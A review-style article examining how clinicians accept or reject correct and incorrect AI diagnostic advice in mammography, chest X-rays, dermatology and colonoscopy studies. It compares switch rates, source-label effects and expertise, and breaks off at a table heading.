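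### Wrong suggestions at three levels of experience

The radiologists used the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), a standard scale from the American College of Radiology. Its main categories run from 1 to 5, with higher numbers indicating greater suspicion of cancer.

| Category | Meaning | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing abnormal | Routine screening |
| 2 | Benign finding | Routine screening |
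| 3 | Probably benign | Another scan in about six months |
| 4 | Suspicious | Biopsy |
| 5 | Very likely cancer | Biopsy |

Confusing BI-RADS categories 1 and 2 doesn't affect the patient's care, but confusing 3 and 4 can cause an unnecessary biopsy or delay a necessary one.

Each radiologist first read 10 mammograms with correct AI suggestions. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, these served to make the system credible. The radiologists then read 40 more mammograms, 12 of them with a wrong suggestion. RSNA, the radiology society that published the study, lists the sizes of the three groups.

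| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong AI suggestions also harmed the readings of experienced radiologists, but less. When a wrong suggestion was too high, inexperienced radiologists followed it more than the other groups did. Their average score on the researchers' measure of bias was 4.0, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced radiologists and 1.2 for very experienced ones.

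All three groups also rejected about a fifth of the AI's right suggestions. The inexperienced radiologists ended up agreeing with the AI 79.7% of the time when it was right and at most 80.2% when it was wrong, so they may not have distinguished between right and wrong suggestions at all. The very experienced radiologists, of whom there were only five, were clearly more discerning, agreeing with it 82.3% of the time when it was right and at most 54.5% when it was wrong.

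Switch rates can't be calculated directly from these figures, because nobody read the mammograms without suggestions first. If radiologists working alone would have read 80% of the 12 misleading cases correctly, the harmful switch rate was at least 75% for the inexperienced group and 43% for the very experienced group. If they would have read 60% correctly, those minimums fall to 67% and 24%. The benefit of correct suggestions is even less certain. They added almost nothing if unaided accuracy would have been 80%, but corrected about half of the inexperienced group's mistakes if it would have been 60%.

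### Studies with an unaided reading

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment that comes closer to measuring harmful switches. Filippo Pesapane's team at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, first alone and then with an AI at least a month later. The team secretly moved 30% of the AI's recommendations up or down by one category. The radiologists saw half of these altered recommendations before deciding and the other half after a first reading.

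Radiologists followed the AI's wrong recommendation in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) when they saw it before making their own reading. When they saw it afterward, they abandoned a correct first reading for it in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%). Some of the 180 first readings were probably already wrong, so the radiologists abandoned more than 33.9% of their correct ones. If 86% of first readings were correct, which was the radiologists' unaided accuracy on the unaltered cases, they abandoned about 39% of them.

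The least experienced pair followed wrong advice in 41.7% of the cases where they saw it first, and the most experienced pair did so in 30.0%. In a final session, the AI also showed heat maps of the areas that influenced its reading, and the overall rates fell to about 17%. Because that session came last, practice with the same cases may explain some of the drop.

Experience gave readers more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of brain scans. When an AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 7 of 30 scans as unremarkable, down from 19 of 30. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Thirty readings per group are too few to establish that experts are immune, but the result suggests that the large effect on Dratsch and colleagues'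 experts may not hold for every task.

### Missed cancers and false alarms

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used a commercial AI's own mistakes, whereas the mammography experiments above used errors planted by researchers. Ten readers from Britain's national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided and again six weeks later with the AI. The AI marked suspicious regions and scored each from 0 to 100. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 healthy patients whose mammograms it had marked.

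| Cases | Median correct without AI | Median correct with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the AI missed | 71% | 39% |
| Healthy patients the AI marked | 21% | 39% |

When the AI did not mark a cancer, readers missed nearly half of the cancers they had detected alone. But they recalled fewer healthy patients than they had alone, even though the AI had marked those patients' mammograms. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, takes this as a sign that readers' scepticism toward the AI's marks was reasonably well calibrated. That is generous, since readers still recalled about 61% of these healthy patients.

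The AI marked any region that scored 10 or more, so a mark was not necessarily advice to recall the patient, and a low score may have reassured readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious on it when they worked alone, but only two did so with the AI. Readers may also have recalled fewer patients of every kind in the second round, regardless of their view of the AI, which would reduce both cancer detection and false alarms. The set contained only six healthy patients without AI marks, too few to test this well.

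Taib and colleagues used eye tracking to look for a cause. On the missed cancers, readers' gaze settled on 0.44 points per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. The researchers interpret this as less searching, but the drop is only about 6%, and readers may also have looked at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

Radiologists can still benefit from AI when its errors are less common. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support.

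In real screening, radiologists seem to discount AI warnings. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports on ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial with nearly 55,000 women. Two radiologists and an AI could each flag a mammogram. Radiologists then discussed the flagged cases and decided which women to recall for further tests.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Share recalled | Cancer among those recalled |
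|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% |
| Two radiologists | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
| AI and two radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% |

For every 1,000 mammograms that only the AI flagged, the radiologists recalled 46 women and found about 10 cancers. For every 1,000 that only one radiologist flagged, they recalled 142 and found about 5. They also recalled women more often when two radiologists agreed than when the AI agreed with one radiologist, although recalls were ten times as likely to reveal cancer when the AI was one of the two that agreed.

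This pattern looks like automation neglect, but selective resistance could explain part of it. If the radiologists recalled only the AI-flagged women whose images showed convincing signs, cancer would be common among those recalled and rare among the rest. Following up the women they did not recall would show how many cancers they dismissed. The trial's researchers also caution that mammograms flagged only by the AI may contain signs that are harder for a radiologist to see.

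### How physicians reason about advice that contradicts them

Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues (2020), in *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?*, asked physicians to think aloud while they used an AI. They had to decide from a CT scan and a table of measurements whether a patient had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). The participants were 68 novices, many of them medical students, and 12 radiologists with an average of nine years' experience. Each diagnosed one patient without advice, one with right advice and one with wrong advice. The researchers told them the AI was 90% accurate, and chose cases in which the scan and measurements clearly supported the correct diagnosis.

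In the main experiment, 77% of novices were right without advice, 90% with right advice and 55% with wrong advice. The published counts allow a rough estimate of how often novices switched to the AI's diagnosis, assuming that nobody abandoned a first diagnosis that matched it. When the AI was right, 4 of the 8 novices who were wrong at first switched to its diagnosis (50%). When the AI was wrong, 12 of the 36 who were right at first switched (33%). The 33% excludes 8 novices who started with the same wrong diagnosis as the AI. Some of them may have taken it from the AI, whose diagnosis was on the screen from the start.

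Jussupow and colleagues identified five patterns of reasoning, some of which come in two forms.

| Pattern | What the physician does | The final diagnosis is right if |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Keeps a first diagnosis that matches the AI's | The shared diagnosis is right |
| Belief conformity: ignoring the AI | Trusts their own ability and dismisses the advice unchecked | The first diagnosis was right |
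| Belief conformity: favoring the AI | Trusts the AI's ability and switches without checking | The AI is right |
| Self-justification | Rechecks only the evidence for their own diagnosis | The first diagnosis was right |
| System-justification: supporting the AI | Looks for evidence that the AI is right | The AI is right |
| System-justification: explaining away | Looks for a reason the AI went wrong | The first diagnosis was right |
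| Active consideration | Rechecks both diagnoses against the evidence | Usually right either way |

When the AI contradicts them, physicians first compare their confidence in themselves with their confidence in the AI. If one is much stronger, they decide without looking at the patient's data again. Otherwise they go back to the data, but many check the evidence for only one of the two diagnoses. One novice saw signs of COPD, read that the AI had found none, and settled on emphysema, a milder diagnosis that seemed to fit both the signs and the AI's finding. Physicians reliably resist the AI selectively only through active consideration, in which they test both diagnoses against the evidence.

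Jussupow and colleagues report that the experienced radiologists ignored contradictory advice more often than novices did, even when the advice was correct. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) is among the papers that still cite this as evidence of expert resistance. But 10 of the 12 radiologists diagnosed correctly without advice. If their first diagnoses were as accurate in the other trials, correct advice would have contradicted only about two of the 12 radiologists.

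The order of the advice also complicates the comparison between radiologists and novices. Eight of the 12 radiologists saw the advice only after the scan and measurements, compared with 21 of the 68 novices, and people at every level of expertise ignored the AI more in that order. Yet the radiologists were more likely than novices to look for a diagnosis that fit the AI's advice, and the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly when the advice was wrong.

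### Why radiologists might do both

A radiologist who discounts all AI advice can still follow a lot of wrong advice if many cases are close calls. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 40% chance that a mammogram belongs in category 4 and a 60% chance that it belongs in category 3. The AI suggests 4, and the radiologist discounts this advice as in the chest X-ray example, multiplying the odds of category 4 by 1.9 instead of 12. This raises the probability of category 4 to 56%, which changes the radiologist's answer. If the radiologist had started at 10%, the same discounted advice would have raised the probability only to 17%, although full weight would have raised it to 57%. The radiologist would therefore follow the AI only on the close call, whether or not its advice was right.

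None of these mammography studies tested this explanation by comparing right and wrong advice on equally uncertain cases. There is some indirect support for it. Jussupow and colleagues' participants were least confident when they favored the AI, but they rated their confidence afterwards, so the disagreement itself may have lowered it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists who changed a category gave a fairly even mix of reasons, including that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked and that they trusted it more than their own judgment.

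Wrong advice could also be persuasive because it agrees with a radiologist's first impression. Jussupow and colleagues found that physicians did little further checking when the AI agreed with them, and an AI that marks nothing may similarly reassure a radiologist who has seen nothing suspicious. Pesapane recommends in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that radiologists form their own reading before they see the AI's. Pesapane's experiment gives this advice little support, since readers followed wrong recommendations almost as often when they made their own reading first (33.9%) as when they saw the AI's first (36.1%). However, the two rates are not strictly comparable, because some readers who saw the AI's reading first would have made the same mistake alone.

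Fear of missing a cancer cannot be the main reason that radiologists follow an AI that has missed one. That fear should make them more willing to follow a false alarm than a false reassurance, which might explain why Dratsch and colleagues' inexperienced readers followed suggestions that were too high. But Taib and colleagues' readers did the opposite, missing more cancers when the AI had not marked them and recalling fewer of the healthy patients it had marked. The Swedish radiologists also dismissed most warnings that came only from the AI. None of these studies varied how harmful a mistake would be, so they cannot show how much that affects radiologists' use of AI.

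## Physicians told that advice came from an AI or from a colleague

The radiologists who followed wrong AI readings of mammograms might have followed a colleague's wrong readings just as often. Researchers can test this with a label experiment, in which all physicians see the same advice but some are told it came from an AI and others that it came from a colleague. Any difference in how the two groups respond can then be attributed to the label rather than the content.

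Real human and AI advice on the same case often differs, so to hold the advice fixed, Kovach and colleagues suggest either deceiving participants about its source or selecting human advisers whose recommendations match the AI's. They also plot data from 2022 in which lay people revised their answers similarly whether the advice was labeled as human or AI. The label also made little difference to the West Point cadets and, apparently, to the national security professionals.

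### Lower ratings, same mistakes

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, ran a label experiment with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. The second group often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them than radiologists do. Each participant diagnosed eight patients from an X-ray, a short clinical description and written advice that gave findings and a diagnosis. The advice was accurate for six patients and wrong for two. The researchers randomised which cases came with wrong advice so that the errors would not be concentrated in easy or hard cases.

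Human experts wrote all of the advice. Some participants read that it came from CHEST-AI, a deep-learning model, and others that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. Both groups read that the source had a record "on par with experts in the field". Each participant saw only one of the two labels.

Participants rated the advice from 1 to 7 on whether they agreed with the findings, found them useful, trusted the source and would consult it again. Radiologists rated advice about half a point lower when it carried the AI label. They also rated wrong advice about a full point lower than accurate advice, so they noticed some of the errors. But the AI penalty did not differ significantly between accurate and wrong advice, which suggests that they marked down AI advice whether or not it was right. The less specialised physicians showed no significant AI penalty (0.2 points) and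 rated wrong advice only 0.4 points lower than accurate advice.

Whether advice was labeled as coming from an AI or a colleague had no significant effect on either group's diagnoses, but wrong advice had a very large effect. Each participant saw two wrong diagnoses, and 28.3% of radiologists rejected both while 27.5% accepted both. If the rest accepted one, these figures imply that radiologists accepted about half of the wrong diagnoses. Gaube and colleagues also report how much better each group did with accurate advice, so the acceptance rate for accurate advice can be calculated too if those differences are in percentage points.

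| Physicians | Accepted accurate advice | Accepted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | about 90% | about 50% |
| Internal and emergency medicine | about 75% | about 62% |

Radiologists were much better than the other physicians at telling right advice from wrong, but they still agreed with wrong advice half the time. These rates don't measure how often advice changed a physician's diagnosis, because nobody gave one before seeing the advice. Some radiologists would have made the same mistakes without advice, particularly as some cases tested known blind spots, such as the area behind the heart. The scoring was also generous, because a physician who rejected a wrong diagnosis got credit for a correct answer, whatever diagnosis they gave instead.

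A radiologist can rate AI advice lower and still be misled by it because the rating and the diagnosis measure different things. Two of the four rating questions were about the source, not the patient. Someone who distrusts CHEST-AI in general may still agree with its finding if nothing on the X-ray contradicts it. Radiologists must also either accept or reject a diagnosis, so a doubt that lowers a rating by half a point may be too small to change their decision. Gaube and colleagues add that the ratings may reflect what radiologists thought they ought to say. Whatever the reason, a survey showing that experts distrust AI is poor evidence that they will reject its wrong advice.

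The experiment doesn't rule out some effect of the label on diagnoses. For radiologists, the published estimate implies that the odds of a correct answer differed between labels by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from about 0.9 to 2.2.

Gaube and colleagues also conclude that physicians vary widely in their susceptibility to wrong advice, but each physician saw only two cases with wrong advice, which is too few to show this. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of rejecting each wrong diagnosis, about 25% would reject both and 25% would accept both. The observed shares were only about three percentage points higher. Chance could also explain why none of the measured traits, including experience and attitude toward AI, predicted who was susceptible.

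The lower ratings did not reappear in a follow-up by much of the same team. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, analysed the responses of 222 physicians to six cases, this time with only correct advice. According to the abstract, physicians rated AI advice higher than human advice, but the ratings differed by no more than 0.04 points among either radiologists or non-task experts, and neither difference was significant. Radiologists were 0.32 points more confident in their diagnoses when the advice was labelled as coming from an AI.

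Physicians in the follow-up also made more correct diagnoses under the AI label. When the X-ray had no marks showing where to look, the label roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer (odds ratio 2.1, interval 1.2 to 3.6). When it had marks, the estimated ratio was only about 1.2. All the advice was correct, so following it more readily could only help, but doing so might have led to more mistakes if some of the advice had been wrong.

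### Equal adoption without checking

Physicians outside radiology also seem to treat the two labels alike. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds*, a 2026 news report, describes a randomised study of medical school faculty in internal medicine. They rated AI consultation advice as highly as a human specialist's, and adopted the recommendations at nearly identical rates whether they believed the source was an AI or a specialist.

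That result counts against algorithm aversion in this group, but equal adoption rates do not show that physicians checked the advice. Suppose 80 of 100 recommendations are right. A physician who adopts 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones adopts 74 in total, and so does a physician who adopts 74% of everything without reading closely. If both ignore the label, each adopts AI and human advice at the same rate, but the first adopts 2 wrong recommendations and the second about 15. In the 2021 X-ray experiment, physicians treated advice the same under either label but did not check it reliably, and they accepted many wrong diagnoses.

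Physicians' satisfaction with AI answers may not depend much on the label either. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians rated language models' answers to difficult clinical questions, first knowing the source and later without knowing it. The median rating was 4 out of 5 both times. However, the physicians had obtained the first set of answers themselves and other people had obtained the second, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the label. By contrast, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) found that experts rated AI answers significantly higher when they did not know the source.

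### How clinicians judge a colleague who uses AI

A physician who trusts an AI's advice may still hesitate to be seen following it. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested how clinicians judge a colleague who uses generative AI. They surveyed 276 clinicians, most of them physicians, at Johns Hopkins Medicine in August and September 2024. Each read about a physician who assessed a patient with diabetes and recommended a new drug to lower blood sugar. The physician used no AI in one version, relied on generative AI as the main decision aid in another, and used it only to verify their decision in a third.

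| Average rating of the physician | No AI | AI to verify | AI as main aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical skill (1 to 7) | 5.93 | 4.99 | 3.79 |
| Competence (1 to 7) | 5.99 | 4.94 | 3.71 |
| Patient's overall experience of care (1 to 5) | 4.48 | 3.72 | 3.08 |

Clinicians rated the skill of a physician who used AI as the main aid more than two points lower than that of a physician who used no AI, although both made the same recommendation. The gap was a little over half smaller when the physician used AI only to verify the decision. The clinicians still rated AI's usefulness for accurate assessment at 4.30 out of 7, slightly above the midpoint, and rated a version customised for their institution at 4.96.

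Some of the penalty may be for seeking help of any kind. Yang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people seemed less competent when they asked for advice, even when the advice improved their decisions. No version of the story had the physician ask a specialist or consult a reference site, so the experiment cannot show how much of the penalty was specific to AI. Clinicians might also reasonably infer that a physician who relies mainly on AI for a routine diabetes decision knows less about diabetes. The respondents were volunteers from one health system, and another 123 people started the survey but did not finish it.

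If physicians anticipate this penalty, they may avoid following AI advice where colleagues can see. They would then discount it indiscriminately, because the penalty is for using AI at all, whether or not the advice is right. Yang and colleagues measured opinions of an imaginary colleague and did not test whether anyone changed a decision to protect their reputation. Participants in the X-ray experiments answered anonymously online and had little reputation to protect, so physicians might follow AI advice less on a ward than in those experiments.

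Malpractice law may instead push physicians to follow AI advice. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with an AI are at greater risk of losing a malpractice suit. Physicians may therefore follow advice they doubt for fear of being sued, or reject advice they believe because they worry about colleagues' opinions, and neither concern helps them recognise which advice is wrong.

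### When the label is evidence

Treating AI and human advice differently is reasonable if one source is more reliable. Suppose a physician has good grounds to think that an AI is right in 70% of similar cases and a specialist in 90%. The physician gets the same diagnosis from either source and checks it against the patient's data. The check may reveal a mild mismatch, which is 5 times as likely when the diagnosis is wrong as when it is right, or a clear contradiction, which is 100 times as likely. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that the diagnosis is right.

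| What the physician finds | Diagnosis from the AI | Diagnosis from the specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because they did not check | 70% | 90% |
| A mild mismatch | 32% | 64% |
| A clear contradiction | 2% | 8% |

A physician who finds a mild mismatch should doubt the diagnosis if it came from the AI and lean toward keeping it if it came from the specialist. Responding differently to identical words is not a bias here. If the physician finds a clear contradiction, the source label hardly matters. The label is most useful when the physician cannot check the advice well, which is often why they asked for it.

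Relying on the label is a bias when the physician has no reason to expect a difference in reliability, or reacts more strongly than the difference justifies. The radiologists' half-point penalty in 2021 looks like a bias by this standard, because both descriptions claimed the same record. But radiologists could reasonably have doubted that claim more for an unfamiliar product than for an experienced colleague. They could also have had good reason to prefer consulting Dr. Johnson again, since Gaube and colleagues note that automated advice usually allows no discussion. That preference would lower the AI's rating without implying that its diagnoses were worse.

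Knowing that advice came from an AI can also be a reason to give it more weight than a colleague's, even if the two are equally accurate. A second opinion is more useful when its errors differ from the physician's own. Two radiologists with similar training may both overlook the top of the lung, while an AI may miss things elsewhere.

"AI" is a broad label, though. Clinicians now use both general models and specialised medical ones. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes a heated dispute over a study in which leading general models outperformed OpenEvidence, a medical search tool. A physician would learn more from the system's name and its record on similar patients than from the label "AI".

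### What may have changed since 2021

The 2021 and 2026 results may conflict less than they seem to. In 2021, radiologists judging advice in their own specialty rated it significantly lower when it was labeled as AI, while physicians in internal and emergency medicine did not rate it significantly lower. The internal medicine faculty in 2026 were more like this second group, because they were judging advice they would normally request from a specialist. The label did not clearly affect what physicians did with the advice in either year. That mainly leaves the radiologists' lower ratings to explain, and those had disappeared in the 2023 follow-up.

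Physicians may also have updated their views as AI improved. In 2021, a radiologist would probably have taken "AI" to mean an image classifier. By October 2026, International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) had reported that Microsoft's system diagnosed more accurately than generalist physicians in a controlled simulation, while choosing tests with lower estimated costs. Physicians who know of such results have good reason to rate AI advice more highly than physicians did in 2021, although a strong result for one system is weak evidence about another.

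Familiarity with AI is another possible cause. *Use of large language models by academic hospitalists*, a survey of physicians who care for hospital patients, notes that clinicians' use of AI has increased rapidly in recent years. Regular use could make physicians more selective by teaching them when a model tends to fail, or it could just make AI advice feel normal. Equal ratings for AI and human advice are consistent with both explanations.

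The AI label still lowers credibility in some settings. In the survey experiment *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, participants found health advice more credible and more worth following when they thought it came from a human nurse rather than an AI. They also found intuitive advice more credible than counterintuitive advice, especially when the risk was high. Judging advice by whether it sounds right can catch obvious errors, but it can also lead people to reject correct but surprising advice, whichever label it carries.

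## Dermatologists and endoscopists given both right and wrong AI diagnoses

Unlike the label experiments with radiologists, two other experiments could show how often wrong advice changed a diagnosis, because they recorded specialists' diagnoses of the same cases with and without an AI that was sometimes wrong. In one, dermatologists hardly ever changed a diagnosis, whatever the AI advised. In the other, endoscopists often changed theirs, and were more likely to do so when the AI was right.

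### Dermatologists who rarely switched

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) analysed responses from 223 people with professional experience in dermatology. Most had answered a single email to members of the German dermatologists' association, and none were paid. The respondents' experience in the field ranged from 0 to 50 years and averaged 15.5.

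Each participant saw 24 images of skin lesions and rated each one on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). They then saw an AI's recommendation on the same scale and could change their rating. The researchers simulated the AI, told participants it was 80% accurate, and had it misclassify five of the 24 lesions, chosen at random. Its recommendations came without explanations, and participants had no information about the patients. An answer counted as correct if it was above 60 for a malignant lesion or at most 40 for a benign one, so anything in between was wrong.

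| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 4,237 | 1,115 |
| Right before advice | 67.3% | 51.0% |
| Right after advice | 70.5% | 43.9% |
| Helpful switches | 139 of 1,384 (10.0%) | |
| Harmful switches | | 82 of 569 (14.4%) |

Liu averaged each participant's rates instead of pooling the judgments and got almost the same result. The RAIR was 0.100, which is a helpful switch rate of 10.0%, and the RSR was 0.851, which corresponds to a harmful switch rate of 14.9%.

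The dermatologists discounted the AI's advice indiscriminately. When the AI was right and they were wrong, they kept their wrong answer nine times out of ten. Their overall accuracy rose from 63.9% to 64.9%, while copying the AI every time would have been right 79% of the time. When they kept an answer the AI disagreed with, they were right in only 28% of cases.

The harmful rate is even a little higher than the helpful one, but the scoring alone could produce that difference. Suppose a dermatologist moves a tenth of the way toward every recommendation, which is about the average weight on advice in this study, and the lesion is malignant. If the AI correctly puts it at 80, the move turns a wrong answer into a right one only from a starting point of 59 or 60. If the AI wrongly puts it at 20, the move turns a right answer into a wrong one from any starting point between 61 and 64. The dermatologist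 gives both recommendations the same weight, yet the wrong one changes the result from twice as many slider positions.

Küper and colleagues conclude that the dermatologists could tell right from wrong advice to some extent, because they gave right advice significantly more weight. The difference is tiny, as both average weights round to 0.1. Right advice also agreed with the dermatologists' first answer more often, 67% of the time against at most 49% for wrong advice, so they may simply have moved more freely toward advice that supported them.

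Dermatologists who trusted the system more made more switches of both kinds. More experienced dermatologists made fewer of both, partly because they trusted the system less. But they were not more accurate, and the AI raised accuracy by about one point both for people with up to five years in dermatology and for those with more. Trust and experience seem to have affected how willing the dermatologists were to switch, but not how well they chose when to do so.

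The harmful rate is less certain than the helpful rate. Each participant saw five wrong recommendations and had initially been right on only two or three of those lesions, so the study can't identify individual dermatologists who were selective. The five lesions were also harder than the rest, with 51% accuracy before advice. An accuracy gap that large would be very unlikely if each participant had received a different random set of errors, so the AI was probably wrong about the same five lesions for everyone. If participants were less sure of themselves on those lesions, they may have accepted the wrong advice more readily. Lesions of comparable difficulty to the rest might have shown some mild selectivity, but they would not have changed the low helpful rate.

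Küper and Krämer earlier used the same design with a general audience, who matched artworks to periods. In Liu's reanalysis of 244 of those participants, the helpful rate was 30.6% and the harmful rate 33.4%. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 17.2 points, compared with 7.1 for the dermatologists. Switching less limited the dermatologists' losses, but they also made helpful switches only a third as often when they were available. Liu treats the comparison as descriptive because the tasks and the people differed. Neither group showed any sign of switching more when the AI was right.

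### Endoscopists who followed right advice more

Endoscopists examine the digestive tract with a camera, and during a colonoscopy they judge whether a growth is an adenoma, which can turn into cancer. In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022) had 21 endoscopists from five countries classify 504 growths in video clips of real colonoscopies. Ten were experts with at least five years of colonoscopy experience, and the other 11 had performed fewer than 500 colonoscopies.

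In the first session, the AI only drew a box around the growth. At least two weeks later, the endoscopists watched the same clips with the AI's diagnosis on the screen. The AI was a real system, GI Genius, and its label could change as the video played, from "adenoma" to "non-adenoma" or to no prediction. Laboratory examination of the tissue determined the correct diagnosis.

The endoscopists took the AI's advice into account. In the second session, they still disagreed with it on only a third of the lesions on which they had disagreed in the first. Correct advice multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 3.48, and wrong advice divided them by 1.85. An endoscopist with a 75% chance of being right alone would therefore have a 91% chance with correct advice and a 62% chance with wrong advice. If the endoscopists had given all the advice the same weight, the odds would have shifted by about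 the same factor in both directions, so the difference is good evidence of selective resistance.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, give the underlying counts.

| | AI right | AI wrong or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | 7,715 | 2,865 |
| Right without AI | 86.0% | 52.1% |
| Right with AI | 94.5% | 41.9% |
| Helpful switches | 827 of 1,078 (76.7%) | |
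| Harmful switches | | 540 of 1,494 (36.1%) |

The 40-point gap between the two rates overstates how well endoscopists told right AI diagnoses from wrong ones. In about 1,500 of the 2,865 readings in the last column, the AI was not clearly wrong. Instead, the endoscopist could not make out a definite diagnosis from the AI or had not noticed one, and without a diagnosis there was no wrong advice to follow.

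Combining the two papers gives a rough estimate of how often endoscopists switched from a right diagnosis to a wrong one when the AI's advice was clear. Reverberi and colleagues report 1,524 cases in which the endoscopist's first diagnosis and the AI's were both definite and disagreed. The endoscopists adopted the AI's diagnosis in 1,047 of them. Suppose the AI was right in 1,000 of the 1,524 cases and the endoscopists followed it in 77% of those. They must then have followed it in about 280 of the 524 cases where it was wrong, a harmful switch rate of 53%. The AI could have been right in anywhere from about 900 to 1,078 cases, which puts the harmful rate between 49% and 57%. By this estimate, the endoscopists were still selective, because they followed the AI more often when it was right, but they gave up a right diagnosis about half the time when the AI clearly contradicted it.

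Some of these switches would also have happened without advice, as with the radiologists who read the same X-rays weeks apart. This affects the odds ratios less, because they compare overall accuracy on the same lesions in the two sessions, and random changes in both directions should largely cancel out.

### How the endoscopists used confidence

The AI did not display a confidence score. According to Reverberi and colleagues, the endoscopists inferred the AI's confidence from how steadily it showed the same label and how often it showed no prediction. The endoscopists rated their own confidence and the AI's on the same four-level scale.

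| | Very low | Low | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI in a disagreement, by own first confidence | 70% | 74% | 67% | 60% |
| Followed the AI in a disagreement, by AI's apparent confidence | 28% | 44% | 83% | 89% |
| AI's accuracy, by its apparent confidence | 67% | 72% | 86% | 91% |

The endoscopists judged the AI's confidence well, since it was right more often when they thought it was confident. Its apparent confidence also mattered far more to them than their own. Some of that may be hindsight, because they rated the AI's confidence in the same session as they made the final diagnosis, and people who have just agreed with an adviser may remember it as confident.

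The AI's apparent confidence can't explain all of the selectivity either. If the endoscopists had followed every clear AI diagnosis at the rates in the second row, they would have accepted about 78% of the right ones and 69% of the wrong ones, a gap of 9 points compared with roughly 24 in the estimate above. The rest of the gap presumably came from what they saw in the video and from ordinary changes of mind between sessions.

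Expertise did not make the endoscopists more selective. Right advice multiplied the experts' odds of a correct diagnosis by 3.2 and the non-experts' by 3.7, while wrong advice divided the experts' odds by 2.2 and the non-experts' by 1.6. Reverberi and colleagues attribute the experts' larger drop to their greater willingness to accept a mistaken AI diagnosis of adenoma. Such caution is sensible if missing an adenoma is worse than removing a harmless growth, but counting harmful switches treats some deliberate caution as a failure to recognise bad advice.

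### Whether the endoscopists and the AI together beat both

Reverberi and colleagues conclude that endoscopists with AI outperformed both endoscopists alone and the AI alone. The improvement over endoscopists alone is clear enough, as accuracy rose from 76.8% to 80.2%. Whether they outperformed the AI depends on how its unclear outputs are scored, because the AI was 72.9% accurate if these count as errors and 84.9% if they are left out.

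Counting the AI's unclear outputs as errors seems harsh, because in practice an endoscopist could decide those cases. By the same rough estimate as before, a clinic that used the AI's diagnosis when it was clear and an unaided endoscopist's diagnosis otherwise would have been right about 82% of the time, slightly more often than the endoscopists were when they weighed the AI's advice on every lesion. *Diagnostic performance of real-time characterization in artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* also reports a high rate of "no prediction", so unclear outputs are not unique to this experiment.

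A trial with live patients found no advantage in combining endoscopists with AI over using AI alone. In *Comparing Endoscopist Diagnosis of Colorectal Polyps Assisted by Artificial Intelligence*, Djinbachian, Haumesser and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 467 patients in Montreal to a diagnosis by the AI alone or by an endoscopist who had consulted it. The AI alone correctly diagnosed 76.3% of polyps and the assisted endoscopists 70.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.19). No endoscopists worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether the AI helped them.

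Later data from Montreal show how hard it is to measure selectivity in routine work. Dubois, Jalal and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Machine Interaction in Optical Polyp Diagnosis*, examined 754 small growths that an AI had labelled neoplastic, a category that includes adenomas, or hyperplastic, which is usually harmless. Among the labels that endoscopists accepted, 10.9% of the neoplastic labels and 31.3% of the hyperplastic labels were wrong. These figures don't measure how often endoscopists accepted a wrong label, and the gap between them may only mean that the AI made more mistakes when it labelled a growth hyperplastic.

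### Why the two groups behaved differently

The dermatologists and endoscopists differed in how often they switched and in whether they switched selectively, and these two differences may have separate causes. Campagner and colleagues also give counts for six other clinical experiments, in which doctors committed to a diagnosis just before they saw the AI's. All but the spinal X-ray experiment used a simulated AI.

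| Task | Helpful switch rate | Harmful switch rate |
|---|---|---|
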